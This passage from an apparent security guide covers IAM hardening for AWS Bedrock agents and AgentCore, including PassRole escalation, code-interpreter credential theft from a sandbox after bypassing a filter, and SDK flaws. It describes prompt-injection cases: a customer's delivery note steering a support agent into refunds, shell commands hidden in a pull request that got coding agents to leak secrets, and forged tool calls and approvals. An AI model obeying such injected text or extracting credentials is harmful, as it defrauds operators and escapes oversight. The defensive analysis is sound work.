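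Counting permissions this way helps find surprises, such as a support agent that can delete files. The count doesn't measure harm, since refunding a payment is only one permission but probably the most valuable to a thief. It also doesn't show the routes to each permission. If the interpreter's role could also invoke `issue_refund`, the total would stay at 21, but an attacker could call the function without going through the gateway and its checks.

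### Passing a role to a new component

Whoever creates a function or an agent chooses the role it runs under, and `iam:PassRole` limits which roles they can choose. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains that `iam:PassRole` is a permission, not an API call. AWS checks it when a user creates a component with a role or changes an existing component's role. The role's trust policy must also allow the service to assume it, and the role and the user must be in the same account.

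`iam:PassRole` gives a user nothing by itself, but it becomes powerful when the user can also create a component and run it. AWS's guide to the permission gives the example of Alice, who isn't allowed to use S3. If she can pass a service a role with S3 access, the service can work with S3 on her behalf.

At the shop, a developer might be allowed to pass `IssueRefundRole` and to create and invoke Lambda functions. This developer could write a new function, run it under `IssueRefundRole`, have it assume `PaymentsRefundRole`, and refund any payment without the checks in `issue_refund`. The developer can't pass `PaymentsRefundRole` directly because it is in another account, but can still reach it through `IssueRefundRole`.

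Datadog Security Labs lists an attack path for AgentCore that doesn't require writing a function. It combines `iam:PassRole` with permission to create a code interpreter, start a session and run code in it. AWS's ready-made policy for AgentCore users, `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess`, grants all four permissions. It lets users pass any role with "BedrockAgentCore" in its name, including the default roles that the starter toolkit and the console generate. The remaining obstacle is the role's trust policy, and AWS's sample trust policy accepts any AgentCore resource in the account and region.

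A role can therefore end up on a component it was not meant for. BeyondTrust (2026) notes that a gateway's role may need to read stored passwords, and that a user could attach that role to an interpreter unless the role's trust policy specifies the gateway's ARN.

A developer who deploys the support agent needs to pass only one role:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/SupportAgentRole",
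  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "iam:PassedToService": "bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com"
    }
  }
}
```

The condition stops the developer from giving the role to another service, such as Lambda, but not from putting it on an interpreter, because interpreters use the same service principal. The role's trust policy has to prevent that. AWS also warns that policies that use tags on the role to control `iam:PassRole` give unreliable results.

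The support agent itself creates no components, so it should not have `iam:PassRole`. An agent that deploys software may need that permission, and its graph then includes every role it can pass to a component it can run.

### Sonrai's work on code interpreters

AWS released a preview of AgentCore in July 2025, and the cloud security company Sonrai soon examined its code interpreters. The default interpreter that AWS supplies has no credentials, but customers can create custom interpreters and give them roles. Any person or program with permission to invoke an interpreter can send it code directly, without going through an agent. Sonrai concludes in *AWS AgentCore* that anyone who can invoke a custom interpreter can effectively assume its role.

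This makes an ordinary audit unreliable. A role's trust policy normally shows who can use the role, but the trust policy of an interpreter's role lists only AgentCore's service principal, not the people and programs that can invoke the interpreter.

Sonrai Security then looked at the interpreters' sandbox mode, which cuts off the internet and most AWS services but leaves S3 available. This mode did not stop the role's other permissions from being used, though a customer might expect it to. *Sandboxed to Compromised* describes how code inside the sandbox could read the role's temporary credentials from the metadata service. AWS had a filter against such code, but the researchers easily bypassed it and used the credentials outside the sandbox to call a service that was unreachable from inside.

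AWS told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behavior and that customers are responsible for giving interpreters suitable roles. It also published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns customers about this.

AWS's position matches how its ordinary virtual machines work, where software also gets credentials from a metadata service. It is less satisfying for a sandbox, because customers use sandboxes to run code they don't trust. Either way, a reviewer should count all of an interpreter's permissions, whatever its network mode.

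For AWS tasks that an agent repeats, Sonrai Security recommends a Lambda function with fixed parameters, which the agent calls through a gateway. At the shop, a function could return the items on one invoice, and an interpreter with no role could add them up. The agent would then not need the nine file permissions.

Some interpreters do need a role, and the customer then has to restrict who can invoke them. Sonrai complained in 2025 that AgentCore supported no resource-based policies. AWS has since added them for runtimes and gateways, but its guide doesn't list interpreters. A service control policy can do the job instead:

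```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeCodeInterpreter",
  "Resource":
    "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:code-interpreter-custom/INTERPRETER_ID",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/SupportAgentRole"
    }
  }
}
```

This policy denies the interpreter to everyone in the account except the support agent. Only administrators of the AWS organization can set such a policy, so a developer who creates an interpreter usually needs their help to protect it this way. The policy also covers only one interpreter, and someone with `iam:PassRole` could attach the same role to a new one, so the shop has to limit that permission as well.

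### BeyondTrust's map of AgentCore

In 2026, BeyondTrust mapped the ways to get a role's credentials out of four kinds of AgentCore component. The permissions in this table are enough when the component already exists:

| Component | Permissions that suffice | Whose credentials the caller gets | Can it run without a role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` | The agent's | No |
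| Harness | `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` | The harness's | No |
| Custom code interpreter | `StartCodeInterpreterSession` and `InvokeCodeInterpreter` | The interpreter's | Yes |
| Custom browser | `StartBrowserSession` and `ConnectBrowserAutomationStream` | The browser's | Yes |

`InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand` runs shell commands with full control of the agent's virtual machine. These commands bypass the agent's instructions, model and content filters. AWS documents the command as a feature and recommends granting it only to those who need to run commands directly, so customers have no reason to wait for a patch.

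The attacker needs the component's identifier and is limited to the component's role. Runtimes that check callers by web token instead of IAM reject the command. An attacker who can also create components and pass roles can start a new runtime, harness, interpreter or browser under any role they can pass that trusts AgentCore. CloudTrail doesn't record the calls in the table unless the customer turns on extra logging.

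Wildcards make this permission easy to grant by accident. `BedrockAgentCoreFullAccess` includes it, as does any policy that allows `bedrock-agentcore:*`. The shop's chat application needs `InvokeAgentRuntime` to send messages to the agent. If a developer wrote `InvokeAgentRuntime*` instead, the application could also run commands on the agent's machine and take the credentials of `SupportAgentRole`. BeyondTrust recommends a service control policy that denies this permission to everyone except a short list of approved roles.

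### Two flaws in the development kit

All of these paths start with a permission that someone granted, but a software flaw can also open a path that appears in no policy. The two package-name flaws in AgentCore's Python development kit let someone run commands in an interpreter without permission to invoke it. BeyondTrust's Sergio Garcia found both in a helper called `install_packages()`.

AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), from June 17, covers the original flaw, which version 1.6.1 fixed. Its July 23 bulletin, *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), covers the way around that fix. AWS lists every version before 1.18.1 as affected by the second flaw, while Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, lists only 1.6.1 through 1.18.0. Whichever range is correct, users of any version before 1.18.1 should upgrade to 1.18.1 or later, since versions before 1.6.1 still have the original flaw.

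AWS gave both flaws the same severity, 7.3 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the standard CVSS scale and 8.4 on version 4.0. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an attacker could get credentials only if three conditions held:

- The application used a vulnerable version of the kit.
- The attacker could influence a package name that reached `install_packages()`.
- The interpreter was a custom one with an execution role.

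The second condition is easier to meet than it may sound, because the name could come from a user, a web page the agent had read, or a list of required packages in someone else's code. "We just needed a package name the validation would accept," Garcia told Smith. AWS advises customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted package names to the helper, and in its second bulletin, it counts model-generated names as untrusted.

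The virtual machine remained isolated, so the attacker's commands stayed inside the sandbox, but the credentials could leave it. The severity scores are the same for every customer, but at the shop the flaws would have exposed nine permissions with the old reporting role and none without it. Even without that role, an attacker could have read any data in the interpreter session.

### AWS's rule, and where it is impractical

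AWS has a rule meant to prevent this kind of escalation, which is that a component's execution role should have "equal or fewer privileges than the users who can invoke it". If every component follows the rule, invoking one gives the caller no new permissions. The role's permissions must be a subset of the caller's, because a role with even one permission that the caller lacks breaks the rule, even if the caller has more permissions overall.

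The rule suits code interpreters. `SupportAgentRole` has none of the nine file permissions, so the shop's interpreter breaks it. The shop could comply by removing the interpreter's role or by copying the nine permissions to `SupportAgentRole`. Copying them would show the agent's power in its own policy without reducing that power.

AWS wrote the rule for AgentCore's browsers, interpreters and runtimes. Applying it to a function with fixed code would weaken security. `lookup_order` lets the agent see one order without giving it permission to read the table. Under the rule, `SupportAgentRole` would need that permission, and anyone who stole the agent's credentials could read orders directly, bypassing any checks in the function. AWS's post on `iam:PassRole` says that workloads typically run with different permissions from the developers who create them.

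Even for runtimes, the rule can be impractical. The chat application needs permission only to invoke the support agent, but to satisfy the rule, its role would also need access to the model, the agent's memory and the gateway. That would make an application exposed to the internet a more valuable target. The shop's customers have no IAM permissions, so if they counted as the "users", the agent's role could have no permissions either. AgentCore offers another way to limit what an agent does for each user. According to AWS, a harness that accepts web tokens can pass on the user's identity, so that tools call other services with that user's limited credentials.

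Gateways have a similar problem, because a caller who needs one tool invokes a component whose role has permissions for all the tools. AWS again recommends passing the user's identity through the gateway so that the services behind it can apply their own limits.

AWS's advice on passing roles offers a more workable test. An older post on the AWS security blog compared the role with the permissions a user already has. The current guide instead tells administrators not to let a user pass a role with more permissions than "you want the user to have". Under this test, a component can lend permissions on purpose, provided that someone has considered what it lends. An interpreter lends its whole role, and the shop is unlikely to want a support agent to be able to delete files in three buckets. `issue_refund` lends whatever its code will do. The shop does want the agent to refund customers, but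 only for their own orders and up to a limit, and `IssueRefundRole` can't check either condition.

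## Letting an agent call a serverless function

To let an agent call a serverless function such as `lookup_order` or `issue_refund`, the shop has to set up IAM policies on who may call it. The function's code has to reject calls it should not carry out, because IAM handles only the policies.

### The function's policy on Agents Classic

On Agents Classic, the permission to call a function belongs in the function's own policy. The one for `issue_refund` follows AWS's sample:

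```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "AllowSupportAgent",
    "Principal": { "Service": "bedrock.amazonaws.com" },
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111111111111:function:issue_refund",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceAccount": "111111111111" },
      "ArnLike": {
        "aws:SourceArn":
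          "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111111111111:agent/SUPPORT123"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

`Sid` is a label that an administrator can later use to remove this one statement. `Principal` is Bedrock's service principal. `Action` allows Bedrock to run the function but not to change its code or settings.

`Resource` is the function's ARN, including the version or alias if the agent calls one. Lambda can keep numbered versions of a function's code, and an alias is a name that points to one of them. AWS warns that a policy with the plain ARN does not cover requests for a version or an alias. If the agent's action group uses an alias called `prod`, the ARN in the policy has to end in `:prod`.

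The `Condition` tests are the same as those in the trust policy of `SupportAgentRole`. Here they block calls from agents in other accounts and from the shop's other agents, but they can't identify who or what prompted the call.

The condition has to use the agent's ARN because `aws:SourceArn` contains the ARN of the resource for which Bedrock is acting. Bedrock uses `SupportAgentRole` for other steps, such as running the model. If the shop put the role's ARN in this condition, it would never match and every call would fail.

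Using the role as the `Principal` would be worse. Bedrock's calls would still fail, because Bedrock doesn't make them under that role, and anyone who stole the role's credentials could call `issue_refund` without going through the agent.

This confusion is common. In *Error when Bedrock agent invoke lambda*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, one person fixed the error with a function policy whose source was the agent's ARN. Another suggested adding `lambda:InvokeFunction` to the agent's role, which has the same drawback as making the role the principal.

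The shop needs the agent's ID to write this policy, so it first creates the function, then creates the agent, attaches the policy, and tests the action group.

### The gateway's permissions on AgentCore

On AgentCore, the permission belongs on the gateway's execution role instead, here called `SupportGatewayRole`. Functions in the same account as the role need no policy of their own:

```
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
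    "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111111111111:function:lookup_order",
      "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111111111111:function:issue_refund"
    ]
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "bedrock-agentcore:InvokeGateway",
    "Resource":
      "arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:us-east-1:111111111111:gateway/GATEWAY_ID"
  }
]
```

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the second statement. Its guide to gateway permissions lists only `lambda:InvokeFunction` as required when the tool is a function. In *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway*, AWS also tells customers to verify that the role has `bedrock-agentcore:InvokeGateway`. Including this permission adds little risk if the resource is the role's own gateway, since the agent can already call that gateway.

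Some gateways also use interceptors, which are functions that process requests and responses in transit. According to AWS's *Permissions for interceptors*, the gateway calls them under the same role, so their ARNs belong in the first statement too.

If the shop lets AgentCore create the gateway's role, AgentCore adds permissions each time someone adds a tool. The shop should check that removing a tool also removes its permission.

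According to AWS, a gateway can call a function only with the gateway's own role, though for some other kinds of tool it can use the original caller's credentials or a token for the user. AWS describes that role's permissions as the upper limit on what any authorized caller can do through the gateway. It recommends separate gateways for tools of different sensitivity, so the shop could give `issue_refund` its own gateway.

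A function in another account needs a policy as well. Suppose the payments team took over `issue_refund` and moved it to the payments account. Its policy would then include this statement:

```
{
  "Sid": "AllowSupportGateway",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/SupportGatewayRole"
  },
  "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
  "Resource":
    "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:222222222222:function:issue_refund"
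}
```

The gateway's role would still need its own permission, specifying the function's new ARN. The payments team should name that role rather than the whole support account, because trusting the account would let its administrators give any other role there access to the function.

### The CDK issue

A bug report for the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which developers use to define AWS resources in a programming language, seems to contradict these instructions. In *addLambdaTarget() fails due to IAM eventual consistency*, adam-weber described a deployment in which AgentCore rejected a request to add a function to a gateway, with an error that the gateway's role lacked permission to call the function, although the CDK had created the correct policy.

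AgentCore had recently started making a trial call whenever a customer adds a function. A new IAM policy takes time to reach all of AWS's systems, and AgentCore made the trial call before the policy had reached them. adam-weber got the deployment to work by adding a statement to the function's policy that allows the service principal `bedrock-agentcore.amazonaws.com`, and proposed that the CDK add the statement automatically.

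The statement is therefore a workaround for a timing problem during setup, and AWS's permissions guide does not require it for ordinary calls. According to AWS's CDK reference page, *class LambdaTargetConfiguration*, the CDK sets up the necessary permissions itself, and the page's example adds no such statement.

The bug report doesn't establish why the workaround helps. If the trial call ran under the gateway's role, a statement about the service principal would not match it. AgentCore may make the call under its own identity, or creating the extra statement may take long enough for the policy to propagate.

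Waiting and retrying is the cleaner fix. A team that needs the workaround should restrict it with the gateway's ARN in `aws:SourceArn`, as adam-weber's proposed code does, and remove it after setup. Without that condition, the function would accept calls from AgentCore on behalf of any customer.

### Full function policies since August 2026

On August 25, 2026, Lambda functions began to accept full IAM policies, AWS (2026) announced. Previously, administrators had to use an operation called `AddPermission`, which is still available. AWS's *Working with resource-based policies in Lambda* recommends the new operation, `PutResourcePolicy`. They differ as follows:

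| | `AddPermission` | `PutResourcePolicy` |
|---|---|---|
| What it writes | One allow statement | A whole policy of up to 20 KB |
| Explicit denies | No | Yes |
| Condition keys | `aws:SourceArn`, `aws:SourceAccount`, `aws:PrincipalOrgID` | All of IAM's global keys |
| Existing statements | Keeps them | Replaces them |

Existing policies continue to work. The Agents Classic policy above doesn't need the new operation, because it has one allow statement and two of the older condition keys. For agents, the main benefit of the new operation is the explicit deny.

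Without one, a developer with broad permissions, or a test agent that may call every function in the account, could call `issue_refund` without appearing in its policy. The caller could also make up the customer's ID and anything else that the function expects to receive from the gateway. This statement blocks everyone except the gateway:

```
{
  "Sid": "DenyAllButSupportGateway",
  "Effect": "Deny",
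  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111111111111:function:issue_refund",
    "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111111111111:function:issue_refund:*"
  ],
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn":
        "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/SupportGatewayRole"
    }
  }
}
```

The second ARN under `Resource` covers versions and aliases, as in AWS's example deny statement. Without it, a caller could avoid the deny by invoking a particular version. The policy needs no allow statement, because the gateway gets its permission from its own role.

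This deny would also block AgentCore's trial call if AgentCore makes that call under its own identity. The shop should test this by adding a tool while the deny is in place.

On Agents Classic, the deny statement would block Bedrock, because Bedrock doesn't call the function under the gateway's role. The condition should instead test whether `aws:PrincipalIsAWSService` is false, which would deny every caller except AWS services. The allow statement would still limit Bedrock to the right agent.

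### Classmethod's tests

The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried the new policies a week after their release. Classmethod's *AWS Lambda Now Supports Full IAM Resource-Based Policies* (2026) describes a function in one account and callers in both that account and another. One test allowed the whole second account to call the function and then denied everyone except one of its roles:

| Caller | Account | Result |
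|---|---|---|
| The excepted role | Other account | Success |
| Another role | Other account | Access denied |
| An administrator | The function's own account | Access denied |

The administrator had AWS's `AdministratorAccess` policy, so the deny works even against people with full permissions in the account. The deny covered only `lambda:InvokeFunction`, so administrators could still read the function's settings, and anyone allowed to replace the policy could remove the deny. It therefore protects against roles with overly broad permission to call functions, but it can't stop an administrator who is determined to call this one.

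In another Classmethod test, a function policy successfully allowed a role in the second account to create an alias for the function. Function policies can therefore grant permission to manage a function as well as to call it, so a reviewer should read the `Action` line of every statement as carefully as the `Principal` line.

The shop shouldn't rely on Lambda to reject a policy that makes a function public by mistake. AWS's *PutResourcePolicy* lists an error for such policies and says that making a function public "isn't allowed", but in Classmethod's tests Lambda accepted a policy that allowed every principal with no conditions. Classmethod did not test whether a stranger could then call the function. The check may depend on a setting or apply only in some cases.

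Classmethod also confirmed that `PutResourcePolicy` removes earlier statements if the new policy omits them. Its test added a statement with `AddPermission`, which disappeared when Classmethod wrote a new policy without that statement. A later `AddPermission` call added a statement to the new policy without removing any.

If an administrator on Agents Classic wrote a policy that contained only the new deny, Bedrock would lose its permission and the agent's next call would fail. Accidentally removing a deny is more dangerous, since nothing stops working. To avoid both mistakes, read the current policy first and send its revision ID along with the new one:

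```
aws lambda get-resource-policy --resource-arn FUNCTION_ARN

aws lambda put-resource-policy --resource-arn FUNCTION_ARN \
  --policy file://policy.json --revision-id REVISION_ID
```

If someone else has changed the policy in the meantime, the IDs don't match and Lambda rejects the update. The revision ID is optional, but Lambda skips this check without it, so scripts should always include it.

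The new `PutResourcePolicy` operation requires the `lambda:PutResourcePolicy`, `lambda:AddPermission` and `lambda:RemovePermission` permissions, so an organization that already denies `lambda:AddPermission` to its developers doesn't need a new rule to keep them from using it.

### Narrow functions with separate roles

IAM can allow or deny a call to a function, but it can't allow some of the function's actions and deny others. For example, a single `manage_order` function could serve several tools by looking up orders, changing addresses or issuing refunds, depending on an argument. Any agent that could call it to look up an order could also call it to request a refund. The function's execution role would need the permissions for all three jobs, so a bug in the address code could expose the refund permissions.

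With separate functions, the shop can give a delivery-tracking agent access to only `lookup_order`. Each function also gets its own execution role, so `lookup_order` can't assume `PaymentsRefundRole`.

Lambda puts the credentials for a function's role in the function's environment variables, according to AWS's *Using source function ARN to control function access behavior*. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the function's code could read them there, and a function that ran a shell command chosen by the model could print them.

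More functions mean more roles and policies to maintain, so giving every operation its own function would be excessive. Two lookups that read the same table can reasonably share one. An operation that needs different permissions or is hard to undo should have its own function.

### Which data the function can trust

The model chooses the arguments, and the model may have read an attacker's text. A function should therefore treat arguments like input from a public web form. It also receives other data that the model can't write directly. On Agents Classic, Bedrock sends these fields:

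| Field | Who sets it | Can the model influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The model | Yes, fully |
| Operation name | The model | Yes, among the operations in the action group |
| The user's latest message | The user | No, but the user can write anything |
| Session ID | The chat application | No |
| Agent's ID and version | Bedrock | No |
| Session attributes | The chat application, and any function the agent calls | Only through a function |

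Session attributes are values that the chat application attaches to a conversation. After a customer logs in, the application can set `customer_id` as a session attribute, and `issue_refund` can then compare that ID with the owner of the order. If the ID were an argument instead, the model could supply any customer's ID.

Functions can return new session attributes with their results, but they should leave `customer_id` unchanged. If `lookup_order` copied one of its arguments into that attribute, the model could choose the customer, and `issue_refund` would rely on that value. Anyone who may invoke the agent can also set its session attributes, so only the chat application should have permission to invoke it.

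On AgentCore, the gateway sends the function the arguments and some details about the gateway and the tool. By default, it doesn't send the customer's identity. The shop has to add that in a way the model can't influence, for example with an interceptor.

### Checking a refund

`issue_refund` should accept as few arguments as possible. It needs an order number but not an amount or a bank account, because the shop's records contain the value of the returned items and the original payment. The agent can use the code interpreter's total to explain a refund to the customer, but the function shouldn't use that total to set the refund amount.

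A simplified version for Agents Classic, in Python, could look like this:

```
def issue_refund(event, context):
    customer = event["sessionAttributes"]["customer_id"]
    args = {p["name"]: p["value"] for p in event["parameters"]}
    order_id = args.get("order_id", "")

    if not re.fullmatch("[0-9]{1,10}", order_id):
        return reply(event, "Invalid order number.")

    try:
        order = orders.update_item(
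            Key={"order_id": order_id},
            UpdateExpression="SET refund_status = :started",
            ConditionExpression=(
                "customer_id = :customer "
                "AND return_received = :yes "
                "AND returned_total <= :limit "
                "AND attribute_not_exists(refund_status)"
            ),
            ExpressionAttributeValues={
                ":started": "started",
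                ":customer": customer,
                ":yes": True,
                ":limit": read_refund_limit(),
            },
            ReturnValues="ALL_NEW",
        )["Attributes"]
    except ConditionalCheckFailed:
        return reply(event, "No automatic refund is available.")

    pay_refund(order["payment_id"], order["returned_total"])
    return reply(event, "Refund issued.")
```

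The code first checks that the order number contains only digits. It then makes a single request to the database, which marks the order as refunded only if the order belongs to the customer, the returned items have arrived, their value is within the limit, and nobody has refunded the order before. If the application has not set a customer ID, the function fails before it reaches the database.

The checks and the update are combined in one request because an agent may call a tool twice, for example after a timeout. If the function read the order first and updated it later, two simultaneous calls could both find no earlier refund and both pay. If the payment fails after the update, the order keeps the status "started" and an employee has to resolve it, which is better than paying twice.

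The function gives the same reply whichever condition fails. If it had a special message for orders that belong to someone else, an attacker could use that message to find out which order numbers exist.

Checking who owns the order doesn't stop the delivery-note attack, because the buyer who wrote the note is the owner. The refund fails because the warehouse has not recorded a return, and the buyer can't change the warehouse's records by writing to the agent. Wherever possible, a function should base its decision on data that neither the model nor the customer can edit.

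`lookup_order` could also omit the delivery note from its reply, since the agent can answer most questions about a parcel without it. The model would then no longer receive customers' text through the note, though it would still receive other text from them.

### Limiting the function's own calls

The checks in `issue_refund` don't help if a developer passes `IssueRefundRole` to a new function that skips them. The condition key `lambda:SourceFunctionArn` can keep such a function out of the payments account. The key contains the ARN of the function whose code is making a request, so the shop can add it to the statement that lets `IssueRefundRole` assume the payments role:

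```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/PaymentsRefundRole",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnEquals": {
      "lambda:SourceFunctionArn":
        "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111111111111:function:issue_refund"
    }
  }
}
```

A different function with the same role can no longer assume `PaymentsRefundRole` unless another statement allows it. The condition doesn't protect against someone who can change the code of `issue_refund`.

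`lambda:SourceFunctionArn` is easy to confuse with `aws:SourceArn`. In the policy of `issue_refund`, `aws:SourceArn` limits which agent can trigger the function, while `lambda:SourceFunctionArn` limits the calls the function makes to other services.

AWS describes several restrictions on the key:

- It works in identity-based policies and service control policies, but not in resource-based ones. The payments team therefore can't test it in the trust policy of `PaymentsRefundRole` and has to rely on the support account to do so.
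- The ARN must be the plain one, without a version or alias. With either of those, the function loses the permission.
- Lambda makes some requests under the execution role from outside the function, such as decrypting its environment variables or reading from a queue that triggers it. These don't include the key, so the condition would break them.

The shop shouldn't assume that the condition stops someone who steals credentials from `issue_refund`. AWS says that Lambda adds the function's ARN to the credentials' context when a request comes from inside the function, so the condition might reject stolen credentials used elsewhere. But AWS also suggests using the condition key to trace leaked credentials, which would make sense only if they still carried the ARN.

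### Direct calls and return of control

An agent can also request an action without AWS running a function. On Agents Classic, this is called return of control. Bedrock sends the operation's name and arguments back to the application that invoked the agent. The application carries out or refuses the action and includes the result in its next request to the agent.

Developers who use Bedrock's models without Agents Classic have a similar choice. According to AWS's *Use a tool to complete an Amazon Bedrock model response*, the application can run the tool itself, which AWS suggests for most uses, or Bedrock can call a Lambda function or an AgentCore gateway. Only Bedrock's Responses API currently supports the second option.

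For refunds, the two approaches compare as follows:

| | Direct call | Return of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out the refund | The function | The chat application |
| Whose permissions apply | The function's execution role | The application's role |
| How the customer's ID arrives | As session data | From the customer's login |
| Asking the customer to confirm | Needs an extra mechanism | The application can show a button |

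Return of control makes it easier to ask the customer to confirm an action, because the application knows who has logged in and can show the order and the amount first. A confirmation button would help if a stranger's text had caused the agent to act against the customer's wishes, such as by canceling an order. It wouldn't prevent the delivery-note attack, because the customer in that case wants the refund.

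The drawback is that the application needs permission to carry out the action. If the shop gave its chat application access to the payment system, an attacker who broke into that application could issue refunds without going through an agent. The application also has to check the arguments as strictly as a function would. This code should run on the shop's server, since customers can alter anything that runs in their browsers.

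The shop can avoid most of this drawback by combining the approaches. `lookup_order` can stay a direct call. For refunds, the agent returns control to the application, which asks the customer to confirm and then calls `issue_refund` with the ID from the login. The application's role then needs only `lambda:InvokeFunction` on that one function, and the deny statement in the function's policy must exempt the application's role instead of the gateway's. An attacker who took over the application could still choose the customer and the order, but `issue_refund` would pay only for returns the warehouse had recorded.

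## What the trust conditions prove and what they leave open

On Agents Classic, `SupportAgentRole` and `issue_refund` accept Bedrock's requests only if `aws:SourceAccount` and `aws:SourceArn` match the shop's account and agent. Bedrock supplies both values by passing on the agent's account ID and ARN when it calls another service for the agent, according to AWS's reference on condition keys. Neither the customer nor the model can change them by writing in the chat.

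A match therefore establishes that Bedrock made the request and reported that it was acting for agent `SUPPORT123` in account 111111111111. An agent's ARN already contains its account ID, so the account test is redundant when the policy specifies the full ARN. It still helps if someone later replaces part of the ARN with a wildcard.

### A function that strangers could call

Leaving out the conditions can open a function to other AWS customers. Taylor-MacLean and Keogh (2023) demonstrated this for the security company WithSecure in *Dangers of a Service as a Principal in AWS Resource-Based Policies*, after finding a client's policy that looked reasonably strict at first. In their lab, they wrote a Lambda function that read a secret from AWS's secret store and returned it. The function's policy allowed calls from API Gateway, a service for publishing web APIs, and had no source condition.

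From a second AWS account, the researchers set up an API that forwarded requests to the function's ARN. Opening the API's web address then ran the function. They needed no permissions in the function's account, because API Gateway made the call and the function's policy allowed calls from API Gateway. Placing the function in a private network wouldn't have prevented this, since API Gateway reaches functions through Lambda's public interface.

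An attacker still has to learn the function's ARN and work out what input it expects. The attack also requires a service that calls functions under its own identity. It fails with services such as EventBridge that use a customer's role, because the function's policy doesn't trust the attacker's role. The research predates Bedrock Agents, but on Agents Classic, Bedrock calls functions the same way API Gateway does. An AgentCore gateway uses a role, as EventBridge does.

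This mistake is still possible. Lambda's console refused to save the researchers' policy without a source account or ARN, but the command-line tool accepted it. In September 2026, Classmethod added S3 to a function's policy as a trusted service without a source condition, and Lambda accepted that too. Taylor-MacLean and Keogh found that automated tools often miss such policies, so a person has to read them.

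Even a correct condition relies on the service to report accurately whom it is acting for. Datadog discovered a flaw in AppSync, another AWS service. A role's trust policy named AppSync with no condition, and AppSync itself was supposed to stop customers from using roles in other people's accounts. Datadog found a way around AppSync's check, and the trust policy then let the request through. A source condition could have blocked the request, but only if AppSync still reported the attacker's account correctly.

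### Who asked, and whether the shop owed them money

Bedrock reports the same agent and account for every customer. Suppose Ben asks the agent to refund his last return, but a caching bug in the chat application has attached Ana's customer ID to his session. The agent finds a coat that Ana sent back to exchange for a larger size. The session ID matches the order's owner and the warehouse has the coat, so `issue_refund` refunds Ana even though she wanted an exchange. The function could have caught the mix-up if it had received a token from Ben's own login instead of a customer ID from the application.

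Even a correctly identified customer may not be owed a refund. Suppose Ana returns a lamp and also gets her money back by disputing the payment with her bank. The orders table has no record of the dispute, so when she asks the agent for a refund, the shop pays her a second time. This happens even though she asked about her own order through the right agent and both source conditions matched. Only the shop's payment records show that it owes her nothing, so `issue_refund` should check them for disputes.

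### What the model had read

The conditions also give the same result whatever text led the model to make the call. The warehouse check in `issue_refund` stops the delivery-note attack if the buyer has sent nothing back. But suppose the buyer has sent in a laptop for a warranty repair, and the warehouse records repairs and returns in the same way. If the delivery note leads the model to call `issue_refund` instead of opening a repair ticket as instructed, the check passes, and the buyer gets both the money and, later, the repaired laptop.

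Coding agents have had similar problems. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked agents in three AI companies' own code repositories. Meged opened a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) and hid shell commands in its description, which looked like a bug report. An agent read the description, got the commands approved and posted their output on the page. In Anthropic's case, the output included secrets.

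Meged blames the software around the model more than the injected text. One step approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output by default. Neither decision was wrong by itself. The laptop refund has the same problem. The agent is allowed to read the order and to request refunds for returned goods, but no policy takes into account that the first action led to the second.

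### Whether the agent has changed since its review

An agent keeps its ARN when someone edits its instructions, model or tools. Suppose the shop approved an agent that asks for confirmation before each refund, and a developer later deletes the instruction to ask, to shorten the chats. A customer has returned a jacket and is still deciding between a refund and store credit. She asks how much the refund would be, and the agent issues the refund without asking for confirmation.

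On Agents Classic, Bedrock sends the function the agent's ID and version, so `issue_refund` could reject any version that nobody has reviewed. That check wouldn't detect a changed document in the agent's knowledge base. AWS Config, which records how resources are set up, can help find other changes. In June, AWS (2026) extended it to nine more resource types, including some from Bedrock and AgentCore.

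An agent's settings can also contain an attack. AWS's *CVE-2026-11393* (2026) describes a flaw in the AgentCore command-line tool, which can import an existing Bedrock agent by generating Python code for it. The tool copied one setting, an instruction about working with another agent, into that code without handling triple quotation marks properly, so someone with access to the same AWS account could write an instruction that became part of the program. If the shop imported its agent and deployed the result, the attacker's code would run under the agent's role.

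### Whether a model chose the call

In all these cases, the function call at least came from a model. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, showed at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that this isn't guaranteed. They gave the name CoreBreak to a group of flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel.

Normally, the software sends the conversation to the model, receives a tool's name and arguments in return, and runs the tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flawed software accepted data in the right format without checking that it came from a model. The details differed:

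| Product | What the attacker needed | What the software accepted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness | Permission to send requests to the harness | A tool call written by the caller | Reject such tool calls |
| Google's Agent Development Kit for Python | A way to change the agent's session history | A forged human approval | Compare the approval with the original call |
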